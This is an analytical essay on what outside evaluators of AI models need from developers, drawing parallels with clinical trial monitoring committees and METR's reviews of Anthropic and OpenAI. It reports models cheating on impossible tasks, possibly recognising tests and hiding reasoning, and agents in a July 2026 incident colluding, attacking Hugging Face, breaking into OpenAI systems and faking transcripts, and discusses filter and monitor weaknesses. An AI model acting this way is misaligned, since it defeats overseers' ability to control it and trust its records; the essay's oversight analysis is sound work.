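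The tests would need to be large enough to show a change. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs as a snapshot and 4 percent after release, evaluators who run each version 100 times would expect about two cases and four cases, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 1,000 runs of each, they would expect about 20 and 40, which chance would be unlikely to produce. A statement that two versions don't differ significantly therefore means little without the number of runs.

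Evaluators could do nearly all their work on proxies and finish with a short check if scores for several models from different developers barely changed in the last month before release. If the scores changed a lot, a verdict on any version earlier than the release candidate would be a poor guide to the product.

To settle whether reviews should be timed to releases or to the calendar, developers would also have to publish when they first saw each serious problem. If most problems first appeared during internal use, before there was a release candidate, reviews at release would come too late to prevent them. If most appeared only after customers had the model, evaluators would use their time better by testing just before release. Developers already have much of this information in their incident records.

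## Whether evaluators need to see the safeguards

A chatbot that gives usable help with a dangerous task only 2 percent of the time may be a weak model, or a strong one behind a good filter. The two differ a great deal once somebody gets past the filter, as in this invented example:

| | Weak model, no filter | Strong model, good filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success with safeguards off | 2% | 80% |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 100% | 2.5% |
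| Success in the public product | 2% | 2% |
| Success for someone with a reliable way past the filter | 2% | 80% |

To tell these apart, the evaluator has to run the same tasks with the safeguards on and with them off. The risk that remains in the public product depends on both results:

chance of harmful help = chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of usable help once past them

The runs with safeguards off give only a rough idea of the last term. Getting past a filter may require phrasing a request so oddly that the answer is less useful, so the evaluator also needs the runs with safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues note that developers sometimes report only results with safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone later found a way around the safeguards.

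A single on-off switch for the safeguards may not be enough, because most products have several layers. Anthropic describes filters that block harmful requests in real time, more powerful ones that search for break-in attempts afterwards, and a group of users whose outputs the real-time filters don't restrict. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 95 percent. Only 0.25 percent of harmful requests get through both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 5 percent do if they miss the same requests. Someone who can test only the whole product can't tell how much each layer contributes, or how much protection would remain if one failed.

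### What a developer could disclose

Charnock and colleagues sort information about safeguards into three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator learns | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of the safeguards, the types of incident the developer tracks, and known weaknesses | Notice that a safeguard is missing |
| Substantial | Filter thresholds and error rates, and how the filters, monitors and refusals are built | Judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, and where they are likely to fail |
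| Comprehensive | Direct access to the filters, the data used to train refusals (including collections of attacks), and internal controls such as rules on staff access | Test each safeguard separately, and check the developer's figures |

The boundary between the upper tiers is a bit blurred, since Charnock and colleagues mention filter thresholds in both.

A threshold is the score at which a filter blocks a request. Suppose a product gets a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a low threshold, the filter catches 95 of the harmful requests but also blocks 5,000 innocent ones. With a higher threshold, it blocks only 500 innocent requests but catches only 70 harmful ones. The developer has a commercial reason to choose the higher threshold, because it annoys far fewer customers. Both versions would appear on a list of safeguards as "a filter for biological misuse".

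A filter's error rate depends on the examples used to test it. A filter that catches 95 percent of the attacks in a developer's collection may do much worse on attacks nobody has collected yet. An evaluator with direct access can run thousands of new examples through the filter without using the model, and can look for subjects that the filter's training data barely covers.

If a model is too weak to do harm even with its safeguards off, an evaluator can judge whether it is safe without knowing anything about them. But developers can rely less and less on their models being this weak. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* dates the change to July 2025, when the company released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology. When a developer argues that a model is safe to release because of its safeguards, an evaluator needs to know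 at least the safeguards' error rates and thresholds to judge that argument.

### A committee that saw only codes

Some data monitoring committees have worked with a similar gap in their knowledge. A masked (or blinded) committee sees the results for each arm, but the arms are labelled only by a code, such as X and Y. Its members can tell that more people are dying in one arm, but not whether those people are getting the drug.

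The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had a committee like this. After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors increasingly prescribed encainide and flecainide, which were very good at suppressing the extra beats. Most doctors assumed that suppressing the beats would save lives, though no trial had shown it.

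DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes how the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set out to check this. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) until one suppressed at least 80 percent of their extra beats. Researchers then randomly assigned them to that drug or a matching placebo. They planned to enrol 4,400 patients and follow them for three years, with death from an abnormal heart rhythm as the main outcome.

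The investigators had designed the trial to look for benefit. Before enrolment began in June 1987, the committee asked for stronger evidence of benefit than they had planned and added an advisory limit for harm. It then saw the following:

| Date | What the committee saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| January 1988 | No outcome data yet | Chose to see coded results, but kept the right to unmask them |
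| September 1988 | 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on Drug X, and 19 among 571 on Drug Y | Stayed masked and planned to meet again in six months |
| 2 March 1989 | More extreme results, now with the codes explained | Asked for a check of the codes and a search for unreported deaths |
| 16–17 April 1989 | 56 deaths on encainide or flecainide, and 22 on placebo | Recommended stopping both drugs |

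Drug Y was the treatment, so the September figures meant that it was killing people. If it had been the placebo, the same figures would have meant that the treatment was preventing about five out of six sudden deaths. If the drugs had done nothing, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 19 would happen by chance only about once in 1,200 trials. But the committee had seen only about 5 percent of the deaths it expected by the end, and the trial was meant to test long-term use, so it made no recommendation.

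The evidence that masking led to deaths is weaker than it looks. Hospitals had been slow to report some deaths, and the complete figures for September were 10 and 22. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 20 trials. The complete figures didn't cross the advisory limit for harm, although the 3 and 19 deaths reported at the time would have. DeMets and Friedman think the committee would have been in a very awkward position if it had stopped the trial and then watched the evidence weaken. A committee that knew which arm was which could also reasonably have continued the trial, but it might have asked for the search for unreported deaths in September instead of March.

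The committee was also slow to learn of the worsening trend. The centre that compiled the data noticed it and told the sponsor in late January. The sponsor saw unmasked tables on 13 February, 17 days before the committee's call.

Totals for the whole trial would have been even less useful than coded results. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7 percent of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.0 percent of the 725 on placebo. Patients on the drugs died at two and a half times the rate of those on placebo, but the combined death rate was an unremarkable 5.4 percent. The organisers had lowered the number of sudden deaths they expected from 425 to 300 because so few placebo patients were dying. Non-fatal problems wouldn't have revealed the danger either, since the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found them equally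 common in both groups. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died or needed resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

Moricizine stayed in the trial because there was too little data to judge it. The organisers also changed the early phase, in which every patient had taken a drug. More patients than expected seemed to have died in that phase, but without a placebo group nobody could tell why, so half the patients now took a placebo for the first two weeks. By April 1991, the coded tables showed 12 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. This time the committee unmasked the results, and found that the 12 had been taking moricizine. Three months later the count was 15 to 3, and the committee recommended stopping the trial.

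The trial also shows the danger of judging safeguards by convenient measures. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, as doctors intended, but they still killed people. Similarly, a filter can block nearly all known attacks and still fail to stop a determined person from getting dangerous help.

### The argument over masking

Supporters of masking say it keeps a committee objective. Members may hope a drug works, but they can't favour it if they don't know which arm received it. Coded tables also do less damage if someone loses them.

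The biostatistician Curtis Meinert opposed masking a trial's monitoring committee in *Masked Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (1998). He argued that competence matters more than objectivity when people's lives are at risk, and that masking takes away information a competent committee needs. A committee should usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, so its decision depends on which arm is doing worse. Masked members also have to ask for two sets of follow-up analyses, one in case the drug is ahead and another in case the placebo is. And some of them will guess from side effects which arm is which, then have to talk as if they hadn't.

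A committee can keep the right to unmask, as the heart trial's did. But Meinert thought members would be reluctant to use it, because asking to see the code would seem to announce that something was wrong. The heart trial only partly supports his view. Its committee did not ask for the codes in 1988, but in 1991, after one bad experience, it soon did.

Like Meinert, the FDA recommends that committees know the actual treatments, both in its 2001 draft and in its 2006 guidance. To prevent leaks from a lost document, the 2006 guidance describes printing the tables with codes and giving members the key separately. This seems clearly better than masking the committee, since it doesn't make the experts any worse at their job.

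AI developers don't seem to give evaluators coded results. The nearest equivalent is a test score with no clear statement of which safeguards were on, as with the two conflicting descriptions of Claude Mythos 5.1. The evaluator then can't tell whether the score reflects the model or the filter.

### Harm without benefit

Other committees know which group got the drug but get only the safety results. They might see 12 strokes on the drug and 4 on placebo without knowing whether the drug has also prevented 60 deaths. They therefore can't weigh risks against benefits, which the FDA calls a committee's most critical responsibility.

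*Stakeholders' Perspectives on Current Issues in Data Monitoring Committees* (Cartwright, Friede and colleagues, 2024) reports that practice is inconsistent on whether committees see results on benefit, and argues that they need appropriate access to them. Strict limits agreed in advance can guard against the false alarms that extra looks at these results would cause.

An evaluator who gets a helpful-only model but no information about the safeguards can show that the model would be dangerous without protection, but can't say whether the protected product is safe to release. A committee that sees a drug's safety results but not its benefits is in much the same position. The parallel isn't exact, because a drug's benefits compensate for its harms, whereas safeguards are supposed to prevent harm.

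### What the government institutes were given

The UK's AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as ongoing work not tied to a single launch. It gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. This level of access is much closer to the top of Charnock and colleagues' scale than to a list of safeguards.

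Testers need to see the policy guidance to know what counts as a failure. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that OpenAI sorts biological content into red, yellow and green. The system immediately blocks red requests, which seek help with weapons work that has no legitimate purpose. Yellow covers information that could be dangerous but also has scientific uses, and usually gets only a general answer. Green is basic science. A tester who didn't know these rules might report a permitted yellow answer as a breach, or not realise that the model should not have given a more detailed one.

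Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, each tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to spot and stop attempts to get round its safeguards. They tested them before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic has continued to give them access to newer systems. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its defences. Testing several versions in a row is useful because the people who found a weakness can check whether the repair works. But outsiders also need to know how much the defences improved, since "strengthened" could mean that attacks became ten times harder or only slightly harder.

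According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought that certain vulnerabilities in the company's agent were useless to an attacker because existing safeguards stood in the way. Researchers then combined them with a known type of attack and could take over another user's agent about half the time. Only an attack on the whole system revealed this problem. A list of safeguards wouldn't have, because it would probably have reflected the engineers' mistaken belief that the other safeguards were sufficient.

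OpenAI says it has continued to work with external testing groups before releases and that their findings help validate its approach. These accounts mostly come from the companies whose safeguards were tested, and companies are more likely to publicise a weakness they have fixed than one they haven't. Testers with deep access did find problems worth fixing, but these accounts don't establish that testers with less access would have missed them.

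### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose the developer repairs its filters, and the evaluators then make 300 attempts to get past them without a single success. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If p were 1 percent, the evaluators would still see no successes about 5 percent of the time. So they can rule out rates much above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n attempts with no successes. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

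A limit of 1 percent isn't very reassuring for a popular product. If people make 10,000 harmful attempts a month, up to about 100 could succeed.

The assumption of independence is often wrong as well. Evaluators might take ten types of attack and try 30 slightly different wordings of each. If each type either works or doesn't, whatever the wording, the 300 attempts amount to only ten independent ones, and the upper limit is about 26 percent.

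The calculation is even less reliable for a skilled attacker. Someone who has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each attempt, and makes 1,000 attempts, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Skilled attackers also learn from failures, so their chances improve. Once they find a method that works, they can repeat it and tell other people. A filter that stops 99.9 percent of attempts today might stop almost none of those that use a method published tomorrow. Anthropic is most worried about methods of this sort, which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field despite the safeguards.

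For determined attackers, measuring how long skilled people take to find a way past the safeguards is more useful than counting failed attempts. "Four experts failed after 200 hours each" is a better guide than "300 attempts failed", but readers would also want to know how much the testers knew about the filters and whether the developer suspended their accounts when it noticed them, as it presumably would with real attackers.

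Real attackers have more time than evaluators. Telling evaluators how the filters work makes up for some of that difference, though some people might object that it gives them an unrealistic advantage. Suppose that a safeguard has 1,000 places where it might be weak, that only one of them is weak, and that a team can check 20 a day. In a five-day test, a team with no inside knowledge has a 10 percent chance of finding the weakness. Attackers working at the same speed would be certain to find it within 50 days. If the developer's error rates let the evaluators narrow the search to the 100 most likely places, they can check all of them in five days.

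### Whether the details would help attackers

An attacker who had the details could use the same shortcut, which is the Frontier Model Forum's reason for limiting what assessors get. Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about them except a secret key. AI filters can't offer that security because they have no key. They work by recognising harmful content, so anyone who knows what they miss can exploit those gaps.

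But some details are much more dangerous than others. Knowing that a filter misses 5 percent of known attacks helps an attacker very little, but a list of those attacks would help a lot. Developers can therefore share error rates fairly freely. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators examine the missed attacks and the filters in a controlled environment, where access expires, covers only what each person needs, and is logged. Evaluators could also use a separate key, like the FDA's. Their written report might refer only to "weakness 7", with the description stored on the developer's own servers. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the description becomes less valuable to a thief, although some weaknesses may be hard to fix.

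An experiment could also settle how much these details matter. A developer would freeze one version of a model and its safeguards and recruit 40 teams of similar skill. Twenty teams, chosen at random, would get the error rates, thresholds and direct access to the filters. The other 20 would get the public product and a list of its safeguards. All the teams would have the same number of hours. Independent judges who didn't know which teams had the details would count the serious weaknesses each team found and compare the teams' verdicts.

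Ten teams in each group may be too few. If eight of the informed teams and three of the others found a serious weakness, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time. With 20 teams in each group, the same proportions, 16 and 6, would be strong evidence of a real difference. Finding 40 teams with the right skills might be the hardest part of the study.

If both groups found the same weaknesses, developers could justifiably keep the details of their filters private. If the informed teams found many more, verdicts from evaluators without the details would be unreliable. But a leak would also help attackers a lot, so the developer should fix the weaknesses and then run a second round, giving new teams the old details to see whether they still had an advantage. If they didn't, a leak would be dangerous only until the fixes were in place, and the case for showing evaluators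 the details would be strong. If they did, developers would have good reason to let evaluators study the filters only under supervision.

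## Whether evaluators need the developer's own results

Outside evaluators can't learn everything about a model or its filters in a few weeks of testing, and the developer's own logs and test records could fill many of the gaps. But the developer wants a good verdict, so evaluators have to decide how much they can accept without checking it themselves.

### From a public summary to the raw logs

If a developer announces that its new model showed no sign of sabotage in testing, it could support the claim in five ways, each revealing more than the one before.

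| What the evaluator gets | Errors it can expose | Errors it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary: "we found no sabotage" | Contradictions with other public documents | Nearly everything else |
| Attestation: formal answers to the evaluator's questions | Problems the developer left out, or finds only when it checks | False or careless answers |
| Methods and sample sizes: say, 40 runs of a staged scenario, with an older model as grader | Tests too small or too artificial to support the claim | Wrong grades and miscounted results |
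| Full reports and transcripts | Bad grading, and awkward results missing from the summary | Anything in records the developer didn't supply |
| Direct queries of the raw data | Gaps in what the developer supplied | Events that nobody logged, and tampering with the logs |

The methods alone can be enough to show that a claim is unsupported. A model that sabotages 7 percent of its runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no sabotage in 40 runs, and reading the transcripts wouldn't change that. But an evaluator who sees only the methods won't notice if the grader marked three clear cases of sabotage as ordinary bugs.

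Direct queries matter because they let evaluators choose which transcripts they examine. If 5 percent of a developer's transcripts show a problem, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one of them. But 100 transcripts picked by the developer might include none, even if nobody is hiding anything. For example, if the problem tends to make runs crash, an engineer who exports only the runs that finished normally could leave out the transcripts that show it.

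An evaluator can choose a different step for each claim, whereas Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels grade an audit as a whole.

### What an attestation is worth

For its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR used what it calls an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions it wants to rely on. The developer states whether it can confirm each one. METR also ran its own tests of the model, and it used the answers mainly to rule out ways those tests could have misled it.

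The public can't see exactly what OpenAI confirmed. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR redacted from its write-up, including details and specific language about the checklist. Sato says none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

METR sent Anthropic a similar checklist later that month and has published the questions, though not the answers, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Among other things, it asked Anthropic to confirm that:

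- it hadn't trained the model in a way that would silently reduce certain dangerous abilities;
- it hadn't penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its chain of thought;
- nobody had seen the model do badly on purpose in an evaluation, at any point in training, and Anthropic had monitoring that should have caught this;
- it knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential to judging how dangerous the model could be.

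An evaluator could hardly settle any of these by querying the finished model. The last item is clever because a developer that confirms it can't later use the excuse that nobody asked about a particular problem.

How much an attestation should reassure anyone depends on how likely the developer is to confirm something false. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer penalised its model's chain of thought. The developer denies it. If this developer would deny it whatever the truth, the chance is still 20 percent. If it checks its records, but carelessly enough to miss such a penalty 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to:

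(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

Suppose the evaluator also interviews an engineer who would contradict a false denial 80 percent of the time, and the engineer agrees with the denial. The chance that the denial is false then falls to about 1.5 percent.

METR tried to arrange this second check. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's answers and to let METR interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. This was a good design, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the checklist.

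### What METR learned by asking again

The most useful result of the 2025 review came from a follow-up question. Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

That mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on Claude Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might have learned not to write down misaligned reasoning, especially under such pressure. The private evidence weakened this argument and slightly lowered METR's confidence in the report, but METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

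Anthropic's first answer looks like an honest mistake. If METR had stopped at the attestation, the mistake would probably have stayed in the report.

Anthropic gave METR estimates of "effective compute", which measure how much computing power a model's training would have needed with a fixed set of methods. The estimates helped to show that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR couldn't verify them directly, even though they were among the few redacted details it considered important to its assessment.

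METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, gives a fuller picture of what private answers can do. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it put more than two dozen questions to the company. It says the redacted information didn't have a large influence on its conclusions. The answers to its questions changed its view of several smaller points:

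| Subject | What Anthropic told METR privately | How METR's view changed |
|---|---|---|
| A scan of training tasks for rewards that encourage power-seeking | The scan failed on 4 percent of the tasks, but staff did a basic check of those | METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor |
| The model refusing less often to help with AI safety research | Why this had changed | METR dropped its objection |
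| Cheating on impossible tasks | The model generally reasoned openly about its cheating | METR dropped its objection |
| A test of secretly completing side tasks | The test had flaws, and the model was probably worse at this than reported | METR worried slightly less about the model and slightly more about Anthropic's other experiments |
| Changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 | Details of the changes | METR doubted that Opus 4.5's behaviour was strong evidence about Opus 4.6 |

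Most of these answers reassured METR, but reviewers tend to ask about the points that worry them, and a developer has good reason to reply with any reassuring evidence it has. It has less incentive to volunteer bad news about a point METR hadn't questioned.

METR still had its two main objections after receiving the private answers. It thought that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence depended partly on the publicly known fact that Opus 4.6 had already been on release for weeks without a major incident.

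### Sixteen employees

Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on Opus 4.6's abilities was a survey of 16 of its staff. In its report, Anthropic said none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR noticed in the system card that three of the 16 had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

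The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or it may have pressured people to give the convenient answer. METR couldn't tell which without a fuller description of what happened. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said no from the start, about 17 percent of its staff could have believed the opposite, and it would not be very surprising for the sample to miss them.

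METR could find this without private access because the system card was public, but it still needed the methods and patience to compare two long documents.

A survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also had problems, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a no. METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

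METR says that with only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. A developer's internal results can therefore be too weak to support a conclusion even when the conclusion is right, and an evaluator with no evidence of its own would not have been able to judge this one.

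### The August 2026 risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report and had very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

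The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the best evidence so far that evaluators need to see more than the public does, because someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

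Anthropic's own model, Claude, made a similar complaint in its review of the risk assessment, which is included in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude described one incident as among the most informative about the models' alignment, but Anthropic removed it entirely from the public version. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract description instead. It isn't clear whether this incident was one of the examples that lowered METR's view of the monitoring.

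METR had far more evidence for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the report and extensive other data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

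Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. This may be consistent with METR's conclusion, though it sounds more reassuring. Suppose a company sets a threshold at twice the normal speed and privately estimates its speed at 1.6 times normal, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.3. It could fairly summarize that estimate as "not yet twice as fast", even though the range makes it plausible that the company is over the threshold.

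An evaluator needs the range and the method behind it to see how close the company is, because "significantly faster" could mean a speed-up of 20 percent or 90 percent. Outsiders can't easily work out the speed-up themselves, because METR had to leave most of the evidence it had found most informative out of its separate assessment of research acceleration.

In all five of these reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low or very low, largely because the models had limited abilities, which outsiders can partly test for themselves. The private evidence mostly changed METR's view of other things, such as how well the monitoring worked and whether a model could hide its reasoning. If models become capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the verdict will depend on those things. That is a reason for developers to share private evidence even if it didn't change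 these five verdicts.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on a hacking test, each working on its own task and supposedly cut off from the others. Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually specific about what the researchers could and couldn't examine.

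| They could examine | They couldn't examine |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted | A small fraction of the agents' activity, missing from the data |
| About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought | Earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| OpenAI staff's answers to their questions | How OpenAI ran its own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat |
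| Seven questions about what the agents did and why they said they did it | What in the models' training had caused the behaviour |

Nor could they query the internal model that was most involved, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the team back for two more days to clear up questions about how it had put the datasets together, and then for another two after the team pointed out that the data was incomplete. The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The team had assumed that "PHASEONE", which recurred in the messages, meant a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, the team learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had been organising much of the work.

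The team had the transcripts but couldn't read them all in the time available. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day, so METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

The transcripts weren't completely trustworthy either. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some of this, all on a small scale. Data monitoring committees don't face this problem, because although hospitals can falsify trial records, the drug being tested can't.

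METR has since said that a full investigation would require investigators to run all the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or the original test environments, and interview staff (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and thinks narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

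### Who prepares the committee's tables

A data monitoring committee also depends on a statistician to select what it sees. If the statistician's tables leave something out, the committee may never think to ask about it. Statisticians have therefore argued for years about whether the person who prepares the tables should work for the trial's sponsor.

The sponsor's own analyst knows the trial best. They might know that one hospital recorded strokes on the wrong form for three months, or that a sudden rise in reported deaths only came from late reports arriving together. An outsider could produce correct tables and miss both. Hiring an outsider also costs money and takes time.

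The usual argument against the sponsor's analyst is that the interim results could reach the people who run the trial. Critics also worry that an analyst whose employer wants the drug to succeed will choose tables that make it look better, perhaps unintentionally.

The FDA's 2006 guidance supports the critics' position. It says a trial's integrity is best protected when the statistician who prepares the unblinded data is external to the sponsor, especially in trials meant to provide definitive evidence that a treatment works. The statistician Stuart Pocock argued in 2004 that a major trial needs three statisticians: one to help run the trial, one to sit on the committee, and one to prepare the committee's interim reports.

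Only part of this applies to AI. An AI developer has already seen its own results, so there is nothing to leak to it. But the worry about flattering tables applies at least as strongly as in trials. A trial's protocol fixes the main outcomes before anyone sees any data, which limits what an analyst can choose. A developer writing a risk report, however, can choose its evidence after seeing all of it.

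There is also a stronger case for involving an insider in AI, because a developer's logs are full of internal names and odd formats, while a trial database has standard forms. The PHASEONE mistake shows how easily capable outsiders can misread such logs. The most practical arrangement is probably for the evaluator to write the query and choose the random sample, then watch an engineer from the developer run the query. The engineer would explain anything strange in the results. This would let the evaluator control the selection without having to learn the whole system.

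### Whether supplied material misleads reviewers

Critics of these reviews say that a reviewer who depends on the company's material will believe whatever the company wants. METR (2026), which assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, did depend on such material. Its primary evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had ten business days of access to the model and ran a small number of its own tests.

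The material developers have supplied so far has contained errors. METR caught several by asking for details, comparing documents or looking at data behind a summary. There is no public sign that either company deliberately deceived METR, and in several cases the company found or admitted the problem once METR asked.

That is reassuring about carelessness but is very weak evidence against fraud, because a company that wanted to deceive its reviewers would also prepare answers to their follow-up questions. METR's methods relied on Anthropic being willing to recheck its training records and report an embarrassing result.

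It would be better for evaluators to treat the developer's material as a set of claims, and check some of them, than to refuse to look at it. An evaluator who refused would miss errors like those METR caught and would have only its own short tests. To guard against being steered, evaluators can also run their own tests and write down what they expect before they read the developer's argument.

METR could also show how much each kind of evidence matters by recording its verdict at several points during a review. It might write one verdict after reading the public report, another after seeing the attestation and methods, and a third after seeing transcripts and logs, then publish all three. This would take very little extra work, and after ten or twenty reviews readers would know how often the later evidence changed the verdict. It wouldn't reveal errors that remained in the final verdict,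 so somebody would also have to compare the verdicts with what happened later.

### Checks against the raw data

Random checks of a developer's figures take little work. An evaluator could pick 30 of the 212 benchmark scores at random and ask to trace each one back to the original runs. If 21 of the 212 were wrong, the evaluator would have about a 97 percent chance of picking at least one of them. The developer wouldn't know in advance which scores would be picked, so it would have to get all of them right.

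The same method works for surveys, incident counts and transcripts. Evaluators can look at the original survey answers, recount one month's incidents, or compare a random sample of transcripts with the ones the developer supplied. The method would have had a good chance of catching a missing answer that somebody had counted as a no.

Random checks are much worse at finding rare incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in that occurred during its hacking tests. After discovering it, Anthropic searched far more widely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

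Suppose an evaluator checked this by reading 3,000 random transcripts from the roughly 472 million that the scan didn't flag, and found no incidents. The evaluator could then be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts contained an incident, but that could still be hundreds of thousands of transcripts.

Anthropic also reports that the scan found all four known incidents again. This is some evidence that the scan works, but one that missed half of all incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. For rare incidents, an evaluator would learn more by planting fake ones. The evaluator could write 100 realistic transcripts of break-ins, varied enough that no single feature would identify them all, and have the developer mix them into the logs without telling the people who run the scan. If the scan found all 100, it would probably miss fewer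 than 3 percent of real incidents of the same kinds. In 2025, METR similarly suggested that Anthropic test its monitors on models with deliberately planted faults, or on incidents that people had already found.

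## What evaluators must keep secret and what they may publish

An evaluator who has read a developer's logs can rarely publish them, and may not even be allowed to describe them. Data monitoring committees reveal even less while a clinical trial is running, but the results they keep confidential normally become public once it ends.

### Why trials hide their interim results

Early results are unstable. Trials often express a drug's effect as a hazard ratio, which is roughly the rate of some event, such as heart attacks, among people on the drug divided by the rate among people on placebo. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means the drug halves the rate. If the drug does nothing and the arms are the same size, the ratio will fall between these two values about 95 percent of the time:

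e^(−3.92/√d) and e^(3.92/√d)

Here d is the number of events so far in both arms combined. With 94 events, the range runs from 0.67 to 1.50, so a drug with no effect could easily seem to prevent a quarter of heart attacks or to cause a third more. With 378 events, the range narrows to between 0.82 and 1.22.

Releasing an early figure can also change the trial. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020), a reporting guideline for trials with planned changes, uses the term "operational bias" for when people learn something about a trial and then run it differently in a way that distorts its conclusions. If the early figures favour the drug, some doctors will stop enrolling patients, because half of those patients would get the placebo. Patients who suspect they are on placebo may drop out or get the drug elsewhere. The trial then has fewer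 patients, and they differ from those who joined at the start.

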